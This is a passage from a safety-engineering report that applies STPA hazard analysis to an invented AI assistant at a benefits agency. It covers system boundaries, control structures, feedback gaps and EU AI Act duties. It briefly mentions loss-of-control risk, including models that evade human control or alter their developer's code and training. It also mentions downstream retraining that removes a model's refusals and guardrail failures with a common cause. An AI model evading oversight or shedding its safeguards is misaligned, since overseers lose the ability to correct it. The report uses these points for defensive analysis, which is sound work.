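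These numbers were difficult to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it reworded the definition, which readers could have taken to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not.

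On November 10 Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Zinner gives a good reason for the rule: benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will decide too late. But outsiders can examine a measurement more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for anyone to check this one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details could help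 other developers go faster.

### Risk identification in the European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to STPA's first step. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and describe scenarios in which each risk could occur.

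A regulator can check whether a developer followed the process, wrote the scenarios and considered the four named risks. It is much harder to judge whether the developer found the right risks, because the Code cannot list every risk the developer should have found. For the four named risks, developers must also define measurable tiers in terms of capability, which again raises the problem of connecting a capability to a harm.

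The word "systemic" also narrows the search. A wrongful hold at one agency is not a systemic risk. If hundreds of agencies used the same model with similar instructions, the total harm could be large, but the developer would have to know about those deployments to recognize it.

### Who decides which losses count

Leveson and Thomas write that stakeholders must identify the losses before the analysis begins, and that management, government regulations or customers may define them. They do not explain whose view should prevail when these groups disagree, or how to include people who never bought the product. The choice of losses matters because each later result in STPA traces back to one. If the agency listed only L-3, the analyst would derive only SC-3, and holding every doubtful payment would look like good safety practice.

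Companies tend to list losses that they themselves would suffer. An aviation example from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, lists four losses, two of which are the airline's losses from delays and reduced profit. Mylius (2025) lists six losses in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, all of them the AI company's, but notes that a full analysis could add others, such as harm to national security.

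Developers can argue that they understand their models best and can act before a legislature does. But they also choose the baseline for judging a new model, which affects how much risk looks acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. If each model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can keep rising without any single step looking unacceptable.

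Anthropic writes that third parties would be best placed to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. It no longer promises to bring its own risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the company has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Both positions point to the need for someone outside the company to enforce a constraint that it may relax when its competitors do.

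Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a law that would move the final decision on the largest risks from companies to public bodies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes risk assessment and outside testing among its five principles. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that regulators could block a model's release or training if they found the risks unacceptable. The law would not bring benefit claimants into the discussion. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input and stakeholder panels, and evidence that involving affected people leads to fairer definitions of the problem. However, they find that methods for involving them remain limited or little used.

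In the agency's case, someone has to decide how much worse a wrongful hold is than a wrongful payment. The developer has no basis for choosing, and the integrator lacks the authority to decide for the public. Lawmakers could set the balance in the benefit rules, and claimants' organisations could argue over it. If nobody sets it before the agency buys the assistant, the integrator's instruction to hold whenever a document is missing will determine it by default.

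## Drawing the system boundary among developers, operators and regulators

The three hazards at the benefits agency are states of payments and case files, so they already place the system boundary around the agency's own process. An analyst working for the developer or the integrator would probably draw the boundary elsewhere and so find different hazards, which different people would have to act on.

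### The boundary rule

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, so the analyst has to decide where it ends. They advise engineers to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control and to treat the rest as environment, because the analysis aims to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, and engineers can do that only for states they can influence. Delfos and colleagues similarly say that an analyst may choose the boundary arbitrarily, but that a safety assessment should include the components the designer controls.

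The system boundary need not be physical. In an STPA glossary for a software project, the Eclipse Foundation notes that a boundary may mark only a division of responsibility, without matching any separation between programs. The benefits assistant fits this description because the model, the integrator's software and the agency's case files could all sit in one data centre, separated only by contracts.

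The boundary of a nuclear power plant leaves out things such as the wind, which nobody controls. For each organisation behind the assistant, most of what lies outside the boundary is a system that somebody else designed and could change. The rule then gives no single answer, because it refers to "the designers" and the assistant has several groups of them. Each can apply the rule correctly and draw a different boundary, the developer around the model, the integrator around the product, and the agency around its benefits process. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) describes a similar split for large language models in cars. A company that puts a general-purpose model into a vehicle has no control over the model's data or training and minimal control over its architecture, so it struggles to manage problems that start there.

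The word "some" is also a problem, because Leveson and Thomas do not specify how much control is enough. The agency has some control over the model, since it can refuse to buy the product. The developer has some control over the agency, since it writes the terms of use and can withdraw access. Each party's boundary would include all the others on a generous reading, but only its own staff and code on a strict one.

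A hazard depends on worst-case conditions in the environment, and the developer's environment includes every integrator and agency. The worst of them might give the model power over payments, tell it to act on incomplete files and never check the result. Under those conditions, almost any output could lead to a loss. To get a usable list of hazards, the developer has to assume that its customers will do certain things properly, and its conclusions then depend on whether they do.

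Risk management standards offer little help in drawing the boundary. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, suggests that each organisation determine its role, such as provider, producer or customer. With general-purpose models, these roles overlap. Some companies are both producer and provider, and customers who retrain a model start to resemble producers. Ziosi and colleagues found limited guidance on boundaries for systems assembled from several vendors' parts, and no standard way to list the dependencies or record who is responsible at each connection. They warn of blind spots at these connections. They also class the problem as a challenge to established risk management, so following the existing standards more carefully would not solve it.

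### Four boundaries for the benefits assistant

The comparison below is this report's analysis of the invented agency, not a published result. A hazard counts as visible here if everything in its description lies inside the boundary, whether or not anyone would notice the hazard when it arises.

If the boundary encloses only the model and its developer, the analysis misses H-1 (a payment on hold while the claimant qualifies) and H-3 (a payment running while she does not), because payments lie outside it. The developer could still study behaviour that contributes to H-1, such as a tendency to assume that a missing document was never sent. But it would have to make up the test files, and nothing inside the boundary would prompt it to include a five-day mailroom delay. H-2, the exposure of case data, is partly visible. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can check which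 of its staff have access to the case files and how long copies remain, but it cannot tell whether the person who requested a file had a right to read it.

A boundary around the product adds the integrator, the standing instructions, the connection to the case files and the command that holds a payment. The integrator can now see half of H-1, because its logs record that a payment is on hold. But whether the claimant qualifies depends on benefit rules and on papers that may still be in the mailroom. The same goes for H-3. For H-2, the integrator can list every file the assistant opens and every account that receives the contents, but it relies on the agency to decide which accounts should receive them. The integrator has strong controls available, since it could remove the hold command, delay it, or make each hold expire unless a caseworker confirms it. But it has no obvious reason to do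 so, because from inside the product the missing tenancy agreement looks like a document the claimant never sent.

An analyst can fully see all three hazards once the boundary includes the agency, with its mailroom, caseworkers and appeals staff. The mailroom's five-day target conflicts with the instruction to hold a payment when a document is missing, and the analyst can see this without knowing how the model works. Successful appeals provide further evidence about H-1 because they reveal holds that should not have happened, but only for claimants who know how to appeal, and often after the rent was due. The agency can change its timetable, staffing and rules for lifting holds, but it cannot retrain the model and may never learn that the developer has replaced it with a newer version.

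The widest boundary includes the developer, the integrator, the agency and the regulator, so the analysis can cover patterns that no single agency can see. Suppose 40 agencies use the product with the same instruction, and each discovers five wrongful holds a month. Each agency may attribute its five to clerical error, but a regulator who received all the reports would see 200 a month with the same cause. However, nobody inside this boundary can direct everyone else. The regulator supervises the others with whatever powers the law gives it, but it does not run the mailroom or write the assistant's instructions.

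| Boundary | Hazards an analyst can see | Who can act, and on what | What the analyst must assume about the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and developer | Part of H-2; neither H-1 nor H-3 | The developer, on training, testing, documentation and terms of use | Integrators write sound instructions, and somebody checks any action that affects a person |
| Product | Most of H-2; for H-1 and H-3, the state of the payment but not the claimant's entitlement | The integrator, on instructions, access to files and the hold command | The model goes on behaving as it did in tests, files are complete, and caseworkers lift wrongful holds in time |
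| Agency, with caseworkers and appeals | H-1, H-2 and H-3 at this agency | The agency, on its mailroom, staffing, appeals and contract terms | The model and product match their documentation, and suppliers announce changes |
| All of these and the regulator | H-1, H-2 and H-3 at every agency that uses the product | Each party on its own part, and nobody on the whole | Lawmakers, courts and banks behave as expected |

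Without any change to the model, the integrator could have prevented the loss of the claimant's rent money by delaying the hold, or the agency could have prevented it by scanning the post sooner. Having two parties who can prevent a loss helps only if one of them takes responsibility for doing so. Delfos and colleagues, drawing on earlier safety research, observe that coordination matters most where responsibilities overlap and at their boundaries. Controllers who share a task may issue conflicting decisions, or each may wait for the other to act.

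### Nested analyses and passed-on assumptions

Leveson and Thomas note that a system may contain subsystems and be part of a larger system. The boundaries in the table are nested this way, since the product contains the model and the agency's process contains the product. The parties therefore do not have to agree on a single boundary. Each can analyse the system it controls, as long as it records its assumptions about what lies outside and gives them to the organisation at the next level out.

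The organisation that receives an assumption can make it true, in which case the assumption becomes a safety constraint on that organisation's own system. It can pass the assumption further out if somebody else is better placed to make it true. It can also reject the assumption, in which case the sender has to redo the part of its analysis that relied on it.

Each party's analysis supports a conditional claim that if its assumptions are true, the behaviour it promises will follow. Before the integrator can rely on the developer's promise, it has to show that the developer's assumptions are true inside the product. To show this, the integrator will usually need assumptions of its own, which the agency then has to check. If nobody checks the assumptions at one level, the developer's claim may still be correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about a claimant's payment.

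In the invented case, the integrator's instruction to hold payments assumes that every document a claimant has sent is in her file when the assistant checks it. If the integrator had written this assumption down, a manager at the agency could have compared it with the mailroom's target and found that it can be false for up to five working days after each delivery. The agency could then have scanned post on the day it arrived, or rejected the assumption and so obliged the integrator to delay the hold, and neither response requires knowledge of machine learning.

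Information has to travel inwards as well. The integrator needs to know how long scanning takes, and the developer would want to know that its model's output can stop a family's income. The developer also has to announce changes to the model, because an update can falsify an assumption everyone has already checked. Enbergs proposed that Dutch welfare agencies use indicators that warn when an assumption behind a constraint no longer holds, and these would fit well here. For example, the agency could count the holds that caseworkers lift because the missing document turned up within five days. A high count would mean that the files are less complete than the integrator assumed.

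The main weakness of nested analyses is that an organisation can pass on only the assumptions it has noticed. An integrator that has never thought about paper post will not mention it, so somebody at the agency has to check the list for omissions. A supplier could also abuse the process by listing hundreds of assumptions that no customer could verify, and after an accident point to the one that failed.

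### Safety elements out of context

The car industry has a formal version of this practice. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, covers parts, such as microcontrollers, that suppliers develop before they know which vehicle will contain them. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the part and what the rest of the vehicle will do, designs the part to meet those requirements, and documents all of its assumptions. The company that builds the part into a vehicle checks these assumptions against the actual design. Where the two differ, it works out the effect on safety and, if necessary, changes the vehicle or has the part changed.

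A chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding for ten milliseconds. The vehicle's engineers can look for that circuit in the design and test whether it restarts the chip in time.

An integrator that buys access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position to the vehicle's engineers, but it has less to check. The chip supplier knows its part will go into a road vehicle and can consult the industry's experience of how vehicles cause harm, whereas the model's developer does not know which industry will use its product. The chip also comes with a written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component has a set of training examples instead. It also finds that the component's validity rests on assumptions engineers cannot check before deployment, in particular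 that the training data varied in every way that will matter. For example, a system trained on scans from a university hospital may do worse at a veterans' hospital with a different mix of patients.

The National Academies discuss components for safety-critical uses such as driving, where the engineers specify and collect the training data themselves. An integrator of a general-purpose model normally has not seen the training data, so it is even less able to judge whether the developer's assumptions hold for benefit claims.

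Engineers can partly make up for this by stating the conditions under which a system may operate and designing it to stop outside them. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The car needs a detector to recognise when those conditions end, and if the detector relies on machine learning, it will make mistakes too. The benefits agency can check some of its assumptions more easily. An ordinary program can compare two dates and block any hold until the mailroom has had its five days, but no such program can confirm that the model interprets a tenancy agreement correctly.

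*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers how two kinds of safety work might be joined. Upstream work concerns the model itself, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people will use it. One suggestion is to analyse a model's guardrails using the downstream concept of common mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once.

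Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, and a filter on its output misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two err independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 produces an answer that reaches the user. But if the wording that causes the model's error also causes the filter to miss the answer, the filter adds no protection and the rate stays at one in 100.

The benefits agency has the same weakness. A caseworker who reviews a hold sees the same file as the assistant, finds no tenancy agreement and confirms the hold. The agency may believe it has two independent checks, but the mailroom's delay makes both fail. An analyst who drew the boundary around the product would struggle to find this, because both the delay and the caseworker are outside it.

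McDermid and colleagues also want knowledge to flow the other way, from research on a model's abilities and limits to the analysis of a particular use. Their example is a language model that a company trains further to plan voyages for autonomous ships. They discuss building a safety case in modules, which would suit nested analyses because each party could argue for its own part and state what it needs from the rest. They describe promising avenues and obstacles but tested none of the proposals.

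### Roles and information duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role, and its roles nearly match the three inner boundaries. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The integrator is a downstream provider, which builds an AI system on such a model. The agency is a deployer, which uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term that includes both providers and deployers.

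The assistant would very probably count as a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If it does, each party has to pass certain information to others.

| Role in the Act | In the example | Information it must pass on | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
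| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer | To integrators: the model's capabilities and limitations, intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements | 2 August 2025 |
| Downstream provider of a high-risk system | Integrator | To the agency: instructions for use, covering intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Agency | To claimants: notice that the system plays a part in decisions about them. To the integrator and authorities: risks and serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |

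The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that affect access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

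The postponement covers most of the information chain. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, while the delay affects the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the integrator's duty to supply instructions and the agency's duties as a deployer. Until December 2027, the developer must document its model for the integrator, but those sections do not oblige the integrator to tell the agency anything. Contracts and other laws, such as data protection law, have to fill the gap.

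Some transparency duties start sooner. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives a start date of 2 December 2026 for providers whose text-generating systems were on the market before August 2026. An assistant that drafts letters could fall under this rule, but the rule concerns synthetic content and would not help a claimant whose payment is on hold.

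A party can also change roles. Under the 2024 text, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose the agency had bought a general office assistant and its own staff had used it to check claims for eligibility. The agency would then have a provider's duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, for a product whose inner workings it could neither inspect nor change.

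The original provider is supposed to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes an exemption for an original provider that has expressly prohibited others from changing its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could add one sentence to its terms and leave the agency to carry out the duties without the necessary documents. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that companies may exploit the definitions in such classifications to reduce their regulatory burden.

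As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider of one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. An integrator that writes standing instructions does no training, and a company that trains the model further on a few thousand case files does only a little, so both stay well below the threshold.

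Small modifications to a model can affect its safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) acknowledges that regulators should start with the companies that train the original models, which are generally well resourced and can take effective safety measures. But a downstream developer can undermine those measures, for instance by retraining a model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. This may take only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. The paper recommends voluntary guidance for both groups and some requirements on the original developers to reduce the risks from later changes. It also recommends that policymakers monitor downstream developers.

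The information that the Act requires parties to share differs from the assumptions they would need to pass on. The developer has to describe its model, but the required list does not include a statement of what the developer expects the integrator and agency to do. The agency would also have to tell the integrator about the mailroom's delay before the first hold, whereas the Act requires deployers to report risks to providers mainly once a system is in use.

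The fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest legal counterpart to an analysis at the agency boundary. Before using a high-risk system of this kind, a public body must describe the process in which it will use the system, who may suffer harm, what human oversight there will be and how people can complain. An agency that described its process in enough detail to include the mailroom could find the problem. The Omnibus postponed this duty too.

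### A wide boundary or a narrow one

The best argument for a wide boundary is that many causes of harm lie between organisations or departments. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, for example, debt collectors misread the "1x1" checkbox, and an analyst who had drawn the boundary around the fraud-signal system alone would have had no reason to visit them. In the benefits example, the boundaries around the model and the product also leave out the mailroom, where the most easily corrected cause of the loss lies.

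The argument for a narrow boundary is that somebody must have the authority to act on the result. One professional whom Delfos and colleagues interviewed said that whoever is responsible "should have the chance to prevent" accidents. Another pointed out that no minister at the time had an affinity for data science, although ministers are responsible for departments that use it. Segeren and colleagues had difficulty writing constraints for a whole sector, which lends this argument some support. A narrow analysis is also easier because the analyst can obtain the documents and question the staff. A wider one would need both the developer's training records and the agency's case files, and neither organisation has a right to see the other's.

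Some recent applications of STPA to advanced AI avoid the dilemma by choosing a case where one company has most of the control. Mylius analyses a language-model agent that an AI company uses for its own research. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) places the boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation, because the danger of losing control of a model is especially acute when the model can alter its developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps its own training. The developer is also the operator in these cases, so the boundary rule gives a fairly clear answer.

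*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds that an analyst could apply the same procedures unchanged to a specific deployment by substituting that deployment's control structure and operating data. This seems right for a deployment at another AI company. At the benefits agency, the analyst would also have to draw a new system boundary, and no single organisation would then have access to all the data.

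An analyst can use one boundary to look for hazards and another to assign the work of preventing them. For the benefits assistant, it makes sense to look for hazards at the agency boundary, because it is the narrowest one at which all three hazards are fully visible, and then give each resulting constraint to whichever party can carry it out. The agency can scan post sooner, and the integrator can make holds expire unless a caseworker confirms them.

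Other constraints are not clearly any one party's responsibility. For example, the agency needs a warning before the developer changes the model, but its contract is with the integrator. It can ask the integrator to get the developer to promise a warning, but a small integrator may lack the bargaining power. A regulator could require every developer to give one. Until someone secures that commitment, the agency has to treat an unannounced model change as one of the worst-case conditions in its environment and remain able to run its payments without the assistant.

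## Building the control structure and checking its feedback

STPA's second step is to map the control structure. Leveson and Thomas put each controller above whatever it controls, so height on the page represents authority. Downward arrows represent control actions and upward arrows represent feedback. Horizontal arrows represent information that two parties exchange without either controlling the other.

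The map shows what each part of the system does, without the technical details of how. It includes an arrow labelled "hold payment" but omits the database behind the hold. Vague labels such as "command" or "status" are of little use, because the analyst will later ask what happens if a particular command comes late or a particular report is wrong. An arrow also doesn't guarantee compliance. The agency's managers can set a scanning target for the mailroom, and the mailroom may still miss it.

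The direction of an arrow in the control structure depends on which party has authority over the other. A pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to respond but has no authority over it, so Leveson and Thomas count the declaration as feedback. A claimant's appeal is also feedback, because it makes the agency review her case again but gives her no authority over the agency. Leveson and Thomas add that mistaking a control action for feedback usually does little harm to the analysis, because a later step also examines missing and late feedback.

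### From responsibilities to feedback

Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. Each responsibility requires a control action and a belief to base it on, and each belief requires feedback. Their example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. The brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs feedback that shows when the aircraft is skidding, which wheel speed sensors can provide. The flight crew has to switch the unit off if it malfunctions, so the crew needs a report of the unit's faults.

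Under constraint SC-1, a payment must not be on hold while the claimant qualifies, so the caseworker at the benefits agency is responsible for lifting wrongful holds. To do so, she needs to know whether the claimant has already sent the missing document, but a document can take up to five working days after delivery to appear in the case file. The mailroom could close this feedback gap by recording each envelope on the day it arrives and scanning the contents later, provided the agency prints a reference number on its reply envelopes.

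Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to expose flaws in it. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe action, a report may go to someone with no power to act on it, or two controllers may send conflicting commands to the same component.

### Two linked hierarchies

Leveson gives a general control structure for regulated industries such as US air transport. It has two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Legislatures are at the top of both. Regulators, courts, insurers, industry associations and unions come next, followed by company management. Below management, the development hierarchy includes the engineers who design, test and build the product, and the operations hierarchy includes the people and machines that run it. Each level adds detail to what it receives from the level above. For example,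 a government standard may require a hazard analysis but leave the choice of method to the engineers.

An aircraft manufacturer directly controls only development, but safe flight also depends on operations, so the development and operations hierarchies need to be linked. The manufacturer tells airlines what its safety analysis assumed about operating conditions, and the airlines report how the aircraft performs over its lifetime. In Leveson's account, manufacturers have the main role in aircraft safety, and the certification authority checks that they are doing it well. She does not hold that safety always needs a government regulator.

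With general-purpose AI, the development side has two companies, the developer and the integrator, and neither manages the other. Development also continues after delivery. While caseworkers are using the assistant, the developer can replace the model, and the integrator can edit its standing instructions.

The table applies Leveson's scheme to the benefits agency, assuming it is in the European Union. The delays are illustrative, except for the mailroom's five working days.

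| Controller → what it controls | Control action | Feedback | What the controller must believe correctly | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operation** | | | | |
| Lawmakers → agency | Benefit rules, budget | Annual reports, audits, press coverage | Whether the rules work as intended | A year or more |
| National AI authority → agency and integrator | Inspections, orders, penalties | Incident reports, complaints | Whether wrongful holds at different agencies share a cause | Months |
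| Agency managers → mailroom and caseworkers | Staffing, targets, review rules | Backlogs, lifted holds, successful appeals | How complete the files are, and how long holds last | Weeks |
| Caseworker → assistant | Lifting a hold, correcting a draft | Hold notices, drafts, file summaries | Whether the claimant qualifies, and which papers the assistant has not seen | Up to a week |
| Caseworker → claimant | Request for a document, decision letter | Documents, phone calls, appeals | What the claimant has received and sent | Five working days for post, months for an appeal |
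| Assistant → payment | Hold | Case file, payment status | Whether a missing document was ever sent | Seconds to place a hold, five working days for post to appear |
| **Development** | | | | |
| Lawmakers → regulators | Legal powers, funding | Enforcement reports, consultations | Where the existing powers fall short | Years |
| EU AI Office → developer | Information requests, evaluations, fines, market restrictions | Documentation, incident reports | What the model can do, and what has gone wrong with it | Weeks to months |
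| Developer → model | Training, updates, withdrawal | Test results, usage data | How the model behaves in products the developer did not design | Days to release an update, months to learn of its effects |
| Developer → integrator | Terms of use, access to the model | Usage data, support requests | What the integrator has connected the model to | Weeks |
| Integrator → assistant | Standing instructions, file access, the hold command | Logs, complaints from the agency | Whether files are complete and the model is unchanged | Minutes to edit an instruction, weeks to hear of harm |
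| **Between the two** | | | | |
| Agency managers → integrator | Contract terms, requests for changes | Release notes, service reports | What the product does now | Weeks to months |

The assistant can stop a payment in seconds, but nobody is likely to notice a mistaken hold for days. In the tenancy agreement case, it placed the hold on the third working day, and the mailroom had until the fifth to scan the post. If the caseworker reviews open holds once a week, the hold could last up to five working days after the scan, or seven in all. An automatic notice whenever a document arrives on a held file would cut this to about two days.

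Another common way to handle delay, Leveson writes, is to move a decision down to a level that gets its information sooner. The agency could let the assistant release a payment itself once the document appears. This would also cut the hold to about two days, but the assistant might accept the wrong document and let a payment run that should have stopped.

The agency's managers can combine fast and slow feedback. In Leveson's example of a public water supply, chlorine readings give an early sign of possible contamination, while laboratory analysis of samples is slower but more accurate. Similarly, the agency's weekly count of lifted holds is a quick but rough sign, and successful appeals are slower but better evidence.

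Sometimes no arrangement of links is fast enough. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a control structure can help designers see that they could not control a planned system and should not build it. The paper is about AI far more capable than people, but the point also applies to smaller design choices. If rent is often due the day after a hold and no feedback can arrive within a day, the integrator has a good reason to remove the hold command.

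### The model as process, controller and feedback

In their 2024 workshop talk *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo proposed that an analysis of AI should start with basic questions, such as what the controlled process is, who the controller is and what its responsibilities are. At the benefits agency, the answers depend on what the assistant is doing.

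The assistant is a controller when it places a hold, and a controlled process when the caseworker corrects its drafts, the developer retrains the model or the integrator rewrites its instructions. When the caseworker asks it to summarise a long file before she reviews a hold, it provides feedback to her.

Barrett and colleagues recognise that AI can be both a controller and a controlled process, and they sketch several ways of arranging people and AI in a control structure. They analyse the simplest in detail, where a person controls a process that contains an AI, but leave out AI that acts as an automated controller, AI that supports a human controller, and the layers of management and regulation above. The benefits assistant involves all of these, so their catalogue of causes would cover only part of its control structure.

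A summary's role as feedback is easy to overlook because it looks like a convenience. Leveson describes how machine operators came to depend on designed feedback. Operators who stood beside their machinery could hear it, feel its vibration and notice its heat. Once they controlled it from a distance, designers had to decide in advance what information they would need. If the designers had not foreseen a situation, they probably had not provided the information for it. At Three Mile Island, operators received a signal that a valve had moved as ordered when it had not, because the signal showed only that power had reached the valve.

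A summary that reads "no tenancy agreement provided" has the same fault. It describes the scanned file, but the caseworker takes it as a fact about the claimant. Engineers can learn an instrument's limits because it shows the same quantity every time, whereas the contents of a language model's summary vary with the file and the wording of the request.

The roles can also produce a common mode failure. If the same model places the hold and then summarises the file, one misreading can affect both the decision and the caseworker's evidence for checking it. She could read the whole file each time, but then the summary would save her no work. A quicker safeguard is to have an ordinary program list every document and its arrival date beside the summary. The analyst should draw the summary and the document list as separate arrows, because only the summary depends on the model.

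A change in permissions can change the role of an output. If the agency lets the assistant send routine letters by itself, a letter that used to be a draft for the caseworker becomes a control action on the claimant. The analyst then has to redraw that part of the structure, even if the model and its instructions have not changed.

### Two companies that can change the same behaviour

What the assistant does with a file depends on both the developer's model and the integrator's instructions, and either company can change its part on its own. Such overlaps in control are a known source of accidents. Leplat, a safety researcher whose work Leveson draws on, cites a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although these were a small percentage of all areas.

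In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an onboard collision avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting advice. One crew followed the onboard system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

The developer and the integrator are more likely to change things at different times than to issue contradictory orders. Suppose the integrator instructs the assistant to hold a payment when a required document is missing. The old model often left a note for the caseworker instead of placing a hold. The developer then releases a new model that follows instructions more literally, and the number of holds triples. The developer's tests show an improvement and the integrator's records show no change to the instructions, so neither company sees any sign of a problem.

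Leveson uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes elsewhere. For example, in 1994, US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The fighter pilots had instructions to switch to an older radio mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list of types omitted these helicopters.

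The agency could detect the change in the assistant before it affected anyone by running the old and new models on the same 500 closed files with the hold command disconnected. If the old model tried to place 10 holds and the new one 35, someone could examine the 25 extra cases before the switch. The developer would need to announce the new version and keep the old one available long enough for the test. The agency would need to take part because it has the files and knows which claimants qualified.

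Shared boundaries cause a different problem, in which each side waits for the other to act. At an iron and steel plant that Leplat describes, a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal broke, the furnace and transport departments each left the repair to the other. Leveson also reports a suggestion that the risk grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their common manager. In the benefits example, the people who train the model and the people who lift the holds have no common manager.

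### Feedback that stops at company borders

Leveson states as a basic principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. The developer's logs do not distinguish a rightful hold from a wrongful one, so its measuring channel is weak where the harm occurs. More logging would not help, because someone at the agency has to add what happened after the hold.

The agency could send the integrator its count of lifted holds each month without exposing anyone's file. If the count was high, the integrator could change the instruction. The developer could also use the count if several integrators passed on similar reports and the pattern followed a particular release.

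In the other direction, the developer knows about changes that the agency is not told about. Telling the agency would not be enough. A benefits manager who read in a release note that the new model follows instructions more closely would take it as good news and have no reason to connect it with rent payments. Only the integrator knows both the instruction and the hold command, so it has to work out what the change means for the agency. Documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits could help, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have adopted such documentation unevenly.

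Suppliers also have to be told when the use of their product changes. Leveson gives the example of heart pacemakers, whose makers originally assumed that only adults would have them and that patients would lie quietly in the doctor's office during programming. When doctors began to fit them in children, the hazard analysis had to be revisited. Likewise, the benefits agency would have to tell its suppliers if it extended the assistant to disability claims.

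### Channels that the law supplies

Contracts can create some of these links, but a small agency may not get the terms it wants. Several laws now create other links, mostly between developers and governments.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). These powers are control actions on the developer. The AI Office can also demand information, which gives it feedback on request. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission's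 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (29 August according to Mondaq, 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. The questions about monitoring come closest to what the benefits agency needs, because a developer that monitors its model in use might notice a jump in holds, though it would not know which holds were wrong.

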